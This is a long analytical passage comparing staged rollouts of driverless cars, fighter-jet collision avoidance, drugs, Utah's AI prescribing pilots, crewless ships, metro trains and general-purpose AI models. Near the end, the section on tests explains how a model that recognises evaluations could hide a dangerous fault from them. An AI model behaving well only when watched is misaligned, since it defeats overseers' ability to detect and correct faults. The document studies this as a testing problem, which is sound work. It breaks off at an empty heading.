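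Later surveys, however, found that U.S. drivers' trust in Level 2 automation rose between 2019 and 2025, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) draws on surveys of about 1,800 to 2,200 drivers a year. Each year, the drivers watched a video explaining the levels of automation and then said how much they trusted each level to make a crash less likely. People also became more comfortable with fully automated trains and less comfortable with robotaxis.

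The foundation questioned 316 of the drivers near the start of the period and again near the end. By the end, about 35 per cent preferred a lower level of automation than before, and about 23 per cent preferred a higher one. Some drift towards the middle is expected, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down, but that alone should not produce so many more moves down than up.

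The survey doesn't show which drivers had used Level 2 themselves. Experience could have made those drivers more open to driverless cars while news coverage made everyone else less so. Still, if trust in Level 2 carried over strongly to driverless cars, there should have been some sign of it as Level 2 spread to most new models. JD Power calls lower-level automation "a critical pathway" to acceptance, but its own index of confidence in self-driving vehicles has barely moved. The index fell from 42 out of 100 in 2021 to 37 in 2023, according to JD Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023), and stood at 39 in both 2024 and 2026.

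Gallup polls show a similar pattern over a longer period. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares answers from 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19 to 31 per cent, but the share who thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18 to 13 per cent.

Some experimental evidence suggests that trust carries over between vehicles of different shapes. Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, compared people's trust in an automated car with their trust in an unfamiliar automated vehicle for pavements, and found that the type of vehicle made little difference. Moving from a car that a person must watch to one with no driver is a different kind of change, because it alters what the person has to do.

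### What a crash does to trust

Late in 2017, 63 per cent of American drivers told AAA that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in California while using Autopilot. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that the share had risen to 73 per cent by April. A ten-point rise in samples of about a thousand is too large to be chance. Early in 2019, 71 per cent were still afraid.

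The survey asked about self-driving cars in general, so it cannot show whether people trusted Uber's competitors less than before. An experiment on public benefits decisions suggests that they might have. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) told people about a mistake by a state government, which they attributed to either an algorithm or an official. People who read about an algorithm were more likely to expect another state's algorithm to fail than people who read about an official were to expect another official to fail. People seem to treat algorithms as a single group, while judging officials individually.

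Surveys showed no similar effect from Cruise's crash in October 2023. AAA found 68 per cent of drivers afraid early that year and 66 per cent early in 2024. JD Power's index was 37 just before the crash and 39 the following year. People may have blamed Cruise alone, or those inclined to worry may already have been worried. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* describes the earlier jump in AAA's figure, from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023. No crash as prominent as Uber's had occurred in that period. Because the surveys are annual, it is hard to tie a change to any one event.

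Regulators distinguished between companies. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in 2018 but let Waymo continue, and California suspended Cruise in 2023 while Waymo kept its permits and later expanded.

### Fighter pilots and a system that takes over

A pilot who is disoriented, distracted or unconscious can fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to the US Air Force, such crashes caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path an automatic recovery would follow and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft will soon be too close to the ground to recover, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

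The Air Force began putting Auto GCAS into operational F-16s in 2014, after flight tests that went back to the 1980s. It gave the system authority to override the pilot from the outset rather than in stages, but limited that authority to the last moments before a crash.

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would have had little patience with a system that kept taking control. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. They set the system to act so late that a pilot who had seen the danger would already have pulled up. Test pilots flew dives and low passes to check for unwanted activations, and pilots in service can override the system. Acting so late leaves a smaller margin for error, and the system cannot prevent every crash.

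Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. The pilots generally trusted the system but kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. They tended to attribute faults to the hardware, and reports of lives saved strengthened their trust. They also did not think an activation damaged a pilot's reputation, which matters because needing rescue could be embarrassing in their profession.

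In one of the best-known saves, over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the desert until Auto GCAS pulled it up. The cockpit video later became public. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are persuasive because the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

Most F-16 pilots will never need the system, so their trust must rest largely on training and on what happened to colleagues. The acceptance argument gives too little weight to trust built this way. Robotaxis have more difficulty building it, because a trip on which a careful car avoids a crash usually looks ordinary. A company can publish video of its cars avoiding collisions, but it picks the clips, and a human driver might have avoided the collisions too.

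The Air Force, not the pilots, decided which aircraft would have Auto GCAS, so self-selection is less of a problem here than in studies of robotaxi riders. But Auto GCAS leaves pilots in charge almost all the time, so their trust in it is weak evidence of whether they would trust a system that flew the whole mission.

### When trust fits the machine

*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable a system is. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* explains that too little trust leads people to reject a useful system and too much leads them to misuse it. A rollout can raise trust and still leave it badly calibrated.

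Personal experience is a poor guide to rare dangers. Someone who takes 50 five-mile robotaxi rides, in a car that has injury crashes at ten times the average rate for human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates, still has about a 99 per cent chance of avoiding an injury crash. The rider would learn a good deal about the car's comfort and courtesy, but almost nothing about whether it is safer than a human driver. The before-and-after studies have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues showed that smooth rides raised trust, but a more dangerous car would probably have given 30 smooth rides too.

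American drivers seem to trust automated systems in almost the reverse order of their crash records. In the AAA Foundation's surveys, they trust Level 2 systems most, although these have shown little or no safety benefit of their own, and trust driverless technology less, despite Waymo's much better record. Some of their caution about driverless cars is reasonable, because the survey described levels of automation rather than particular products, and Waymo's record doesn't guarantee that another company's car is safe.

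Overtrust is most dangerous when the system still depends on a person. Drivers who supervise a Level 2 car tend to pay less attention as they get used to it, and its name can mislead them before they ever drive it. AAA's 2023 survey found that 22 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without any supervision. In 2019 IIHS asked about 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the others. The difference must therefore have come from the name itself or from what drivers had already heard about the system.

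Overtrust can also affect people outside the car. About one in five adults told Batur and Pendyala that they would step into the road more readily if the approaching car drove itself than if a person was driving, and people who had taken a driverless ride were about three times as likely to say so. That might be sensible in front of a Waymo, but it is less so in front of a car with weaker software, and a pedestrian can't easily tell which kind is approaching.

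Auto GCAS carries a similar risk. Its display shows pilots when an automatic recovery is near, and Ho and colleagues noted that this cue could change how they fly. Pilots might start to treat it as a guide to how low they can safely fly.

### What regulators respond to

CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* (2026) advises operators to move carefully as they try to win over consumers, regulators and elected officials. These groups often disagree. In August 2023, for example, California's commissioners approved driverless taxi services across San Francisco over the city's objections, while surveys showed public confidence falling. The state has kept approving expansions since then, so broad public trust was evidently not a requirement.

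In 2023 California's legislature voted by large majorities to require a trained human in every heavy autonomous lorry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the authority to regulate these vehicles. The DMV's new rules of April 2026 allow companies to work towards driverless lorries.

By contrast, in February 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxi services outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Officials in both states had access to the same Waymo safety record, so the record cannot explain why the other state kept expanding the service while New York would not let it begin.

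Technical agencies don't always act on their data either. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the plane keep flying even though the agency's own analysis forecast more crashes. It grounded the plane only after a second crash, when most other authorities had already acted.

These are only a few cases, but they suggest that public opinion matters most when elected officials decide whether to allow a service at all. Once an agency has the power to issue permits, the company's conduct seems to matter more, as it did for Cruise. A company trying to enter a new state therefore benefits more from public trust than one seeking to add freeways to an existing permit.

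Trust may also depend on regulation. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four adults thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were as likely to think so as those who had not. If people trust the cars partly because they expect someone to check them, a regulator who relaxed the checks because trust was high would remove one reason for that trust.

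## Staged autonomy in medicine, shipping and rail

In the United States, a drug's maker usually tests it in stages, first on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients and finally on up to about 3,000, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether doctors may prescribe it. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed approving driverless cars in a similar way. They argued that regulators face the same difficulty with both, because drugs and driverless cars enter surroundings that keep changing, before anyone knows all the factors that make them work or fail.

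The scheme has three phases. In early-phase testing, the developer uses simulations and closed tracks to find the conditions in which the car fails. In transitional testing, the developer tests the car on real roads, starting in easy conditions, and deliberately puts it into situations that need checking. Confirmatory testing then measures how reliably the car drives in ordinary traffic, at first with trained engineers supervising. An agency modelled on the FDA would decide whether a car passes each phase. It could demand all of the developer's data and order changes after approval.

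The agency would approve hardware, software and a set of operating conditions as one package. A delivery lorry approved for fixed routes between depots would need new tests before it could deliver to any address in the city, even with the same software. London and Danks also consider two million accident-free miles "relatively uninformative" without details of where the car drove. California partly meets this objection by requiring test miles throughout the operational design domain (ODD).

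### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Large drug trials usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a placebo, so the placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial of this kind in which heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common among patients taking Vioxx as among those on a placebo. Heart attacks are common anyway, so a doctor who saw one in a Vioxx patient would have had little reason to blame the drug.

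London and Danks' phases include no control group, so their agency would have to compare driverless cars with the crash records of human drivers. That comparison requires disputed adjustments for the choice of streets and for unreported crashes. A ride-hailing app that offers both robotaxis and human drivers could instead run a randomised trial, assigning willing passengers to one or the other. At the rates on Waymo's safety hub, a million five-mile trips in each group would produce about 3 injury crashes among the robotaxis and 19 among average human drivers. A trial of that size could detect a large difference in injuries but would be far too small to compare deaths.

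Passengers in such a trial could consent, but pedestrians and other drivers could not. London and Danks concede this, but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable and that their agency could at least halt a trial that went badly. Medicine offers a partial precedent in American rules that allow some trials on emergency patients who cannot consent, provided that the researchers first consult the local community and publicise the trial. But those patients must stand to benefit directly from the treatment, whereas a pedestrian gains little from a passing robotaxi.

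A drug's formula also stays the same after approval, so the trial results still apply to what the pharmacist sells, whereas a robotaxi's software may change many times a year. London and Danks want the agency to re-evaluate the car after any change to its hardware, software or operating conditions. This would protect against a bad update, but it could delay an urgent repair, such as Waymo's correction for school buses.

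### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is handing medical decisions to software in stages. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review.

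A 2026 agreement between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla relaxes certain state rules for twelve months. It is not an endorsement, and Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Every party must sign any change to the safety protocol.

The 3/n rule for crash-free miles can also put an upper limit on the rate of wrong prescriptions.

| Patients | What the physician does | Upper limit after a clean record |
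|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription first | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Finding no errors in the first stage is therefore compatible with about 12 wrong prescriptions among the next 400 patients, who may already be using the treatment by the time a physician looks. Finding none in all 500 is compatible with 60 errors among the next 10,000. The weekly checks may also be slow to find a problem. If 1 per cent of prescriptions were wrong, a physician who checked 20 a week would need 15 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error.

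These limits would be alarming for a blood thinner but are easier to accept for acne creams, because a poor choice of cream will usually cause irritation or fail to work. Utah's choice of a low-risk task protects patients more than the number of reviews does.

The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every error. A prescription that the physician corrects must count as a failure, as a safety driver's intervention does. But if the physician sees only the information that the AI collected, the physician and the AI may both mistake another skin condition for acne, and the error will not be recorded.

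### Renewing old prescriptions

Utah's first pilot of this kind, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed provider has already written. Renewal is in one sense easier, since the provider has already chosen the drug, but this pilot covers a much wider range of drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

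Accounts of the first gate differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, states that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 per cent.

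The two versions would provide very different evidence. A clean record of 250 renewals puts an upper limit of 1.2 per cent on the error rate in either case, but 250 renewals spread across 191 drugs average little more than one per drug. The AI might handle blood-pressure tablets well but repeatedly overlook a blood test that patients on another drug need, and a review of 250 mixed cases could easily miss that error. Counting by class would give a separate limit for each class, much as counting different road closures tests a robotaxi better than counting miles.

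After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. In a small sample of cases, the AI had recommended renewal 72 per cent of the time, and physicians agreed with only 91 per cent of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reports.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. In its own analysis, which used a published rating scale, Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as carrying between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The state did not yet have good evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

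The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the AI's refusals as well as its approvals. A wrongly refused renewal can leave a patient without medicine. A gate that counted only bad approvals would reward an AI for refusing too often.

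In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter making that recommendation. The state continued the pilot and approved Nolla's pilot six months later.

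The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the staging itself, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that physician review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" after the first cases. Supervision decreases in any staged rollout, so this alone is a weak reason to reject one. The objection is stronger when the evidence for reducing supervision is a few hundred cases spread over nearly 200 drugs.

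A state also cannot waive federal law. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* discusses whether the renewals system should go through FDA review as a medical device. If it should, Utah's approval would be only one of two required, as the DMV's is for robotaxis in California.

### Approving updates in advance

A company can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes to a medical device's software along with the device itself. It does this by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*, an option Congress wrote into law in 2022. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application.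 Other significant changes still need one.

The maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it with images from a new model of scanner. The plan could allow the release only if the new version finds at least as many strokes as the approved version, with no more false alarms, on scans that the developers did not use in training. Comparing each version with the approved one also stops small declines from adding up, as they could with the Boeing 737 MAX.

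This lies between California's approach, which leaves ordinary software updates to the company, and London and Danks' re-evaluation after every change. It could work for driverless cars to some extent. A regulator could approve in advance any update that stays within the same ODD and passes an agreed set of scenarios.

But the evidence would be weaker for robotaxis than for scans. Specialists can establish whether each test scan shows a stroke, so the maker can measure accuracy directly before release. A robotaxi company cannot measure injury crashes before release, and its test scenarios may omit the one that would reveal a fault. The release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses would have failed such a test only if the scenarios had included a car waiting for a bus.

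### Ships without a crew

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. When it reviewed its older rules between 2018 and 2021, it had used four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with some automated functions | Yes |
| Two | People elsewhere, though seafarers can take over | Yes |
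| Three | People elsewhere | No |
| Four | The ship's own system | Not needed |

The new code instead uses "modes of operation", defined by whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. For example, a ship could navigate autonomously in open water and switch to remote control near a port. The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires a description of each mode's limits during a voyage. This is more informative than one number for the whole ship and avoids the confusion that "Level 4" causes for cars.

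The country where a ship is registered decides whether to approve it. The owner or developer first submits a preliminary design. Once the authority approves that design, testing, final approval and operation follow in that order, although some steps can overlap. The ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, but the code's approval process sets no maximum accident rate.

A ship can start operating during the testing step under a provisional certificate limited to a particular area and period. The code calls for extra protection in these tests, such as a different mode of operation from the one in the final design. A ship designed to sail without a crew could therefore begin with one. Simulation may supplement full-scale tests but cannot replace them.

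After a ship is approved, major software changes require a new survey, as does a change in the remote centres that operate it. If a centre has approval to control one ship, the authority may need to review its assumptions before the centre takes on a second. The number of vehicles per remote worker also matters for robotaxis, since one event can strand many vehicles at once.

Fallback is harder at sea than on the road because a car can often stop at the roadside within seconds, while a ship with a failed engine may drift for days before help arrives. The code therefore covers how the ship enters a safe state, stays in it and recovers from it.

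The IMO is also introducing the rules themselves in stages. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The agenda for the Maritime Safety Committee's December 2026 session included a framework for the "experience-building phase", in which countries will report how the code works in practice. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a schedule of work on a mandatory code in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Under its road map, the committee will check late in the process whether the mandatory code is mature enough, and it can change the start date.

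A voluntary phase lets governments correct a bad rule before it becomes mandatory. It will provide much less evidence about accident rates, because few crewless ships exist and only the countries that choose to use the code will gain experience with it. If 50 ships operated for four years without a serious accident, the upper limit on the estimated rate would still be 15 serious accidents per 1,000 ships per year. By comparison, fewer than one in 1,000 large conventional ships are lost in a typical year. The phase is more likely to reveal an unclear certificate or an impractical staffing rule than to show that autonomous ships are safer.

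### Trains without drivers

Driverless trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s, in Kobe from 1981 and in Lille from 1983, decades before Waymo's driverless taxis. Railway engineers use five *grades of automation*, which, like SAE's levels for cars, describe who does what:

| Grade | What the system does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight |
| 1 | Brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal | Drive |
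| 2 | Drives between stations | Watch from the cab, and usually work the doors and start the train |
| 3 | Drives, with nobody needed in the cab | Look after doors and emergencies |
| 4 | Does everything, including handling most faults | None needed |

Metro lines reached Grade 4 early because their builders had removed most of what makes driving hard. The rails steer the trains. Tunnels, fences and viaducts keep cars and pedestrians away, and many driverless lines have platform doors that open only when a train is in place. The trains run the same few kilometres every day, and one operator usually controls both the trains and the track.

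The signalling system also knows roughly where every train is, so a train does not have to recognise the one ahead. A metro train travelling at 80 kilometres per hour (about 22 metres per second) and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs almost 250 metres to stop:

braking distance = v² ÷ (2a) = 22.2² ÷ 2 ≈ 247 metres

A metro driver in a curved tunnel often cannot see far enough ahead to stop in time. Signals therefore kept trains apart long before trains ran without drivers, so automation took over a job in which human eyesight was not the main protection. Stopping is also a good fallback on a metro line, because the signalling holds back the trains behind.

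Grade 2 train operation is safer than Level 2, the corresponding stage in a car, because an independent protection system stops the train if the driver fails to notice another one ahead. A Level 2 car has no independent system that guarantees a clear road. London's Victoria line has used Grade 2 since it opened in 1968, and its drivers spend much of their time supervising, as the driver of a Level 2 car does.

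The operator of Paris Métro Line 1, which dates from 1900, automated the line in steps. It first installed platform doors. From November 2011 it ran driverless trains alongside trains with drivers, and by the end of 2012 every train was driverless. Mixing the two was manageable because the same signalling protected both.

The safety evidence for a driverless line comes mainly from engineering analysis and test running. Under European railway standards, the most critical signalling functions must not fail dangerously more than about once in 100 million hours. As with aircraft, engineers have to calculate this rate instead of measuring it in tests.

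The calculation can omit a possible failure. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the motors from receiving the command to change direction, but the control system behaved as if they had received it.

Automation has advanced more slowly on ordinary railways, where people and vehicles use level crossings, animals wander onto the track and trees fall across it. Trains there have to detect obstacles that signalling systems do not. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains since 2018, but in a sparsely populated part of Western Australia. Robotaxis operate in busy areas, and could benefit from the railway method only where somebody can control the surroundings, such as in a fenced port or on a dedicated bus lane.

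### Construction robots on the Moon

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) proposes giving construction robots more independence in phases. A robot would have to meet each phase's measures of success before moving to the next. The method draws on experience with self-driving cars, aircraft, the International Space Station and Mars rovers. The first robots would probably work away from people, so a failure would cost money but hurt nobody. Later ones would work near habitats and astronauts.

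The proposal uses a framework by Hobbs and colleagues (2023) that separately scores a system's technical maturity and the trust that people can reasonably place in it, each from 1 to 9. Comparing the two scores is a practical way to track calibrated trust, as long as the trust score reflects test results and not just how confident people feel.

A signal takes up to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock in real time. NASA's Perseverance used automatic navigation for 88 per cent of its driving in its first year there. The Moon is close enough for operators on Earth to control robots remotely at first, which allows a supervised stage. But a mission will have only a few robots and will attempt each task a limited number of times. Ten successes in a row leave an upper limit of about 26 per cent on the failure rate (the 3/n shortcut gives 30 per cent, which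 is slightly too high). The method has been applied only to a planned mission, so no results yet show whether its thresholds are set well.

### What each gate measures

| Field | What the gate mainly measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Patients' health compared with a control group | Rare side effects |
| Utah's AI prescriptions | Agreement with a physician | Mistakes that both make, and what happens to the patient later |
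| FDA change plans | Performance on agreed tests | Clinics that differ from the test data |
| Ships | Risk assessments and full-scale tests | The accident rate in service |
| Metro lines | The calculated reliability of the protection system | Faults that the analysis left out |
| Lunar robots | Success at set tasks | Failures too rare to appear in a few attempts |
| Automatic landing | The share of landings that succeed | Fatal accidents, which are far rarer than failed landings |
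| Driverless cars in California | Miles driven, plus a safety case | How well the car drives, unless the safety case shows it |

Most of these gates measure a substitute for safety, because the harm is too rare or too slow to develop for regulators to count it. Practice landings are a better substitute than miles driven, because a failed landing is a failure of the task itself, while a mile may contain nothing difficult. California could move closer to the aviation model by requiring a certain success rate at specific tasks, such as passing roadworks or responding to an officer's hand signals.

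Medicine has less need for substitute measures when the outcome is common and appears quickly. Utah could randomly assign consenting acne patients to Nolla's AI or to a doctor and compare their skin after three months. About 400 patients in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share who improved. The trial would not need many more patients than the pilot's first two stages already include, and it would measure whether the treatment worked instead of whether a physician agreed with it.

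## Whether general-purpose AI can be deployed the same way

A general-purpose AI model can write a letter, a computer program or a treatment plan, and its users decide which. Developers often release such models in stages, as robotaxi companies do with cars. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it wants to keep "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles".

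In cars and aircraft, staged deployment depends on six conditions. The table compares how well they hold for a model that anyone can use and for an AI *agent* that a hospital or power company gives more authority over time. An agent can act through software as well as produce text. A *hosted* model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. A developer can also publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

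| Condition | Cars and aircraft | Agent in a hospital or power company | Model for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Chosen streets, runways and weather | Achievable with narrow permissions | Fails, because users choose the tasks |
| Failures that people can see and count | Crashes, failed landings | Achievable with logs and independent checks | Partly holds if hosted, fails for weights |
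| Known amount of use | Miles, landings, flight hours | Holds | Holds if hosted, fails for weights |
| Version that stays fixed long enough to judge | Holds for aircraft, less well for robotaxis | Achievable by contract | Up to the developer if hosted; users can alter weights |
| Harm that grows with exposure | Mostly holds | Holds for local mistakes only | Fails for catastrophic misuse |
| Practical way back | Tighter limits or a grounded fleet | Holds while staff can still do the work | Holds if hosted, fails for weights |

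### An agent with growing authority

A hospital might first let an agent draft orders for routine blood tests, with a nurse approving each one. Later the agent could place those orders itself, and then order scans too. The hospital can build each limit into its ordering software, so that an agent permitted to order only blood tests cannot prescribe morphine, whatever it concludes from a patient's notes. Narrow permissions serve much the same purpose as a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD). They work less well with broad tools, because an agent that can send email or run programs can do nearly anything that staff do by those means, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

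The ordering system records how many orders the agent places, but not which ones are wrong. Unlike a crash, a test that the agent should have ordered but didn't leaves no record. To find such errors, the hospital could ask clinicians to choose tests for a random sample of patients without seeing the agent's choices. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 comparisons without a dangerous disagreement would put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of dangerous errors. At 500 decisions a day, that limit would still allow a dangerous error every two days.

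The record also applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and the tools it can use, so changing any of these weakens the earlier evidence. The hospital could require its supplier not to change the model for six months, but it would then have to wait for improvements.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar rule for AI developers themselves. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. An auditor could make an exception in an emergency. The rule would guarantee time for testing, but not that the tests were hard enough, which is also the weakness of California's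 mileage requirement.

Harm grows in proportion to exposure as long as each mistake stays local. If an agent orders ten times as many blood tests, about ten times as many patients should get a wrong one. At a power company, mistakes in scheduling tree-cutting near the lines stay local, but one wrong command to a high-voltage switch could black out a city. Limiting a trial to a single control room would not prevent that if the room controls the whole grid. The company would have to keep the agent from operating those switches, or rely on independent equipment that blocks dangerous commands, like the protection system on a metro line.

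Running many identical copies of an AI system makes its safety record look longer than it is. If 200 hospitals run the same agent for a year without serious harm, they gain 200 years of experience with ordinary conditions but may have none with a new format for laboratory results, which every copy could misread in the same way. Robotaxi fleets share this weakness, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Hospitals could reduce the risk by introducing updates and new data formats at a few sites first.

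Any of these organisations can revoke an agent's permissions within minutes, but someone then has to do the work. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to order tests, or let their skills fade, no longer has a practical way to order them without the agent. Revoking permissions also does not recover a patient's file that the agent has already sent to the wrong person.

### A model that anyone can use

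A developer can forbid certain uses of a public model and block some requests, but it can't confine the model to a district. It can also limit who has access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends releasing a hosted model to a few selected customers first, because the developer can then update or withdraw every copy with little disruption.

Such a trial counts how much the system is used, but the next stage may be much larger. Suppose 1,000 testers each make 20 requests a day for 30 days and nobody finds a dangerous answer. After these 600,000 requests, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is 5 in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could therefore give up to 5,000 dangerous answers a day. The developer can reduce this risk by expanding in smaller steps.

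Smaller steps do not help if the testers differ from the people who come later. Trusted partners are unlikely to try to build a weapon, and someone who wants to can wait for the general release. The developer can hire people to attack the model's safeguards. Their attempts are better evidence about misuse than any number of well-meant requests, but the people hired may not think of everything the public will.

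Publishing the weights removes most of what makes staging useful, because the developer can no longer count the uses, correct the copies or recall them. The developer may also lose control of when the weights are released. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

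Even measuring the use of published software is difficult. Abraham and colleagues wanted to compare incidents with use, and for robotaxis they could take mileage from California's records. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, assuming that a bookmark lost half its value every two years. Bookmarks don't measure how many fake videos each person made.

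Hosting a model before publishing its weights can still reveal faults while the developer can fix them. But nobody can reverse publication, so it needs much stronger evidence than a larger hosted trial would.

### When a system recognises a test

Like the Volkswagens in the diesel scandal, AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody has programmed them to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why outside tests just before release are insufficient.

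Suppose a model has a fault that causes dangerous behaviour in 1 per cent of cases, except when the model recognises a test. If it never recognises one, 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. If it recognises nine tests in ten, about 3,000 are needed for the same chance. If it recognises every test, no amount of testing can expose the fault, and a perfect score is no evidence that the fault is absent.

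A general-purpose model may behave well only because people are checking it, which would undermine the step from supervised to unsupervised operation. A robotaxi company can count its safety drivers' interventions as failures, but people checking such a model would have no failures to count. More realistic tests help, and OpenAI now bases some of its tests on records of real work with its coding assistant, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still lists models' awareness of being tested among the issues that affect how well results carry over to real use.

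### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It therefore published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

During those nine months, four outside organisations studied the model. Cornell University, for example, examined how susceptible people were to machine-written disinformation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported minimal evidence of misuse. They monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but little sign of skill. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

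OpenAI released increasingly capable versions of the model in stages, but it couldn't limit how much each version was used because anyone could copy it once it came out. A clean record for a small version is limited evidence about a more capable one, much as a car's record on city streets is limited evidence about how it will perform on freeways. OpenAI also couldn't control the pace alone, since students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but the lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any.

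### Reviews before staff use and release

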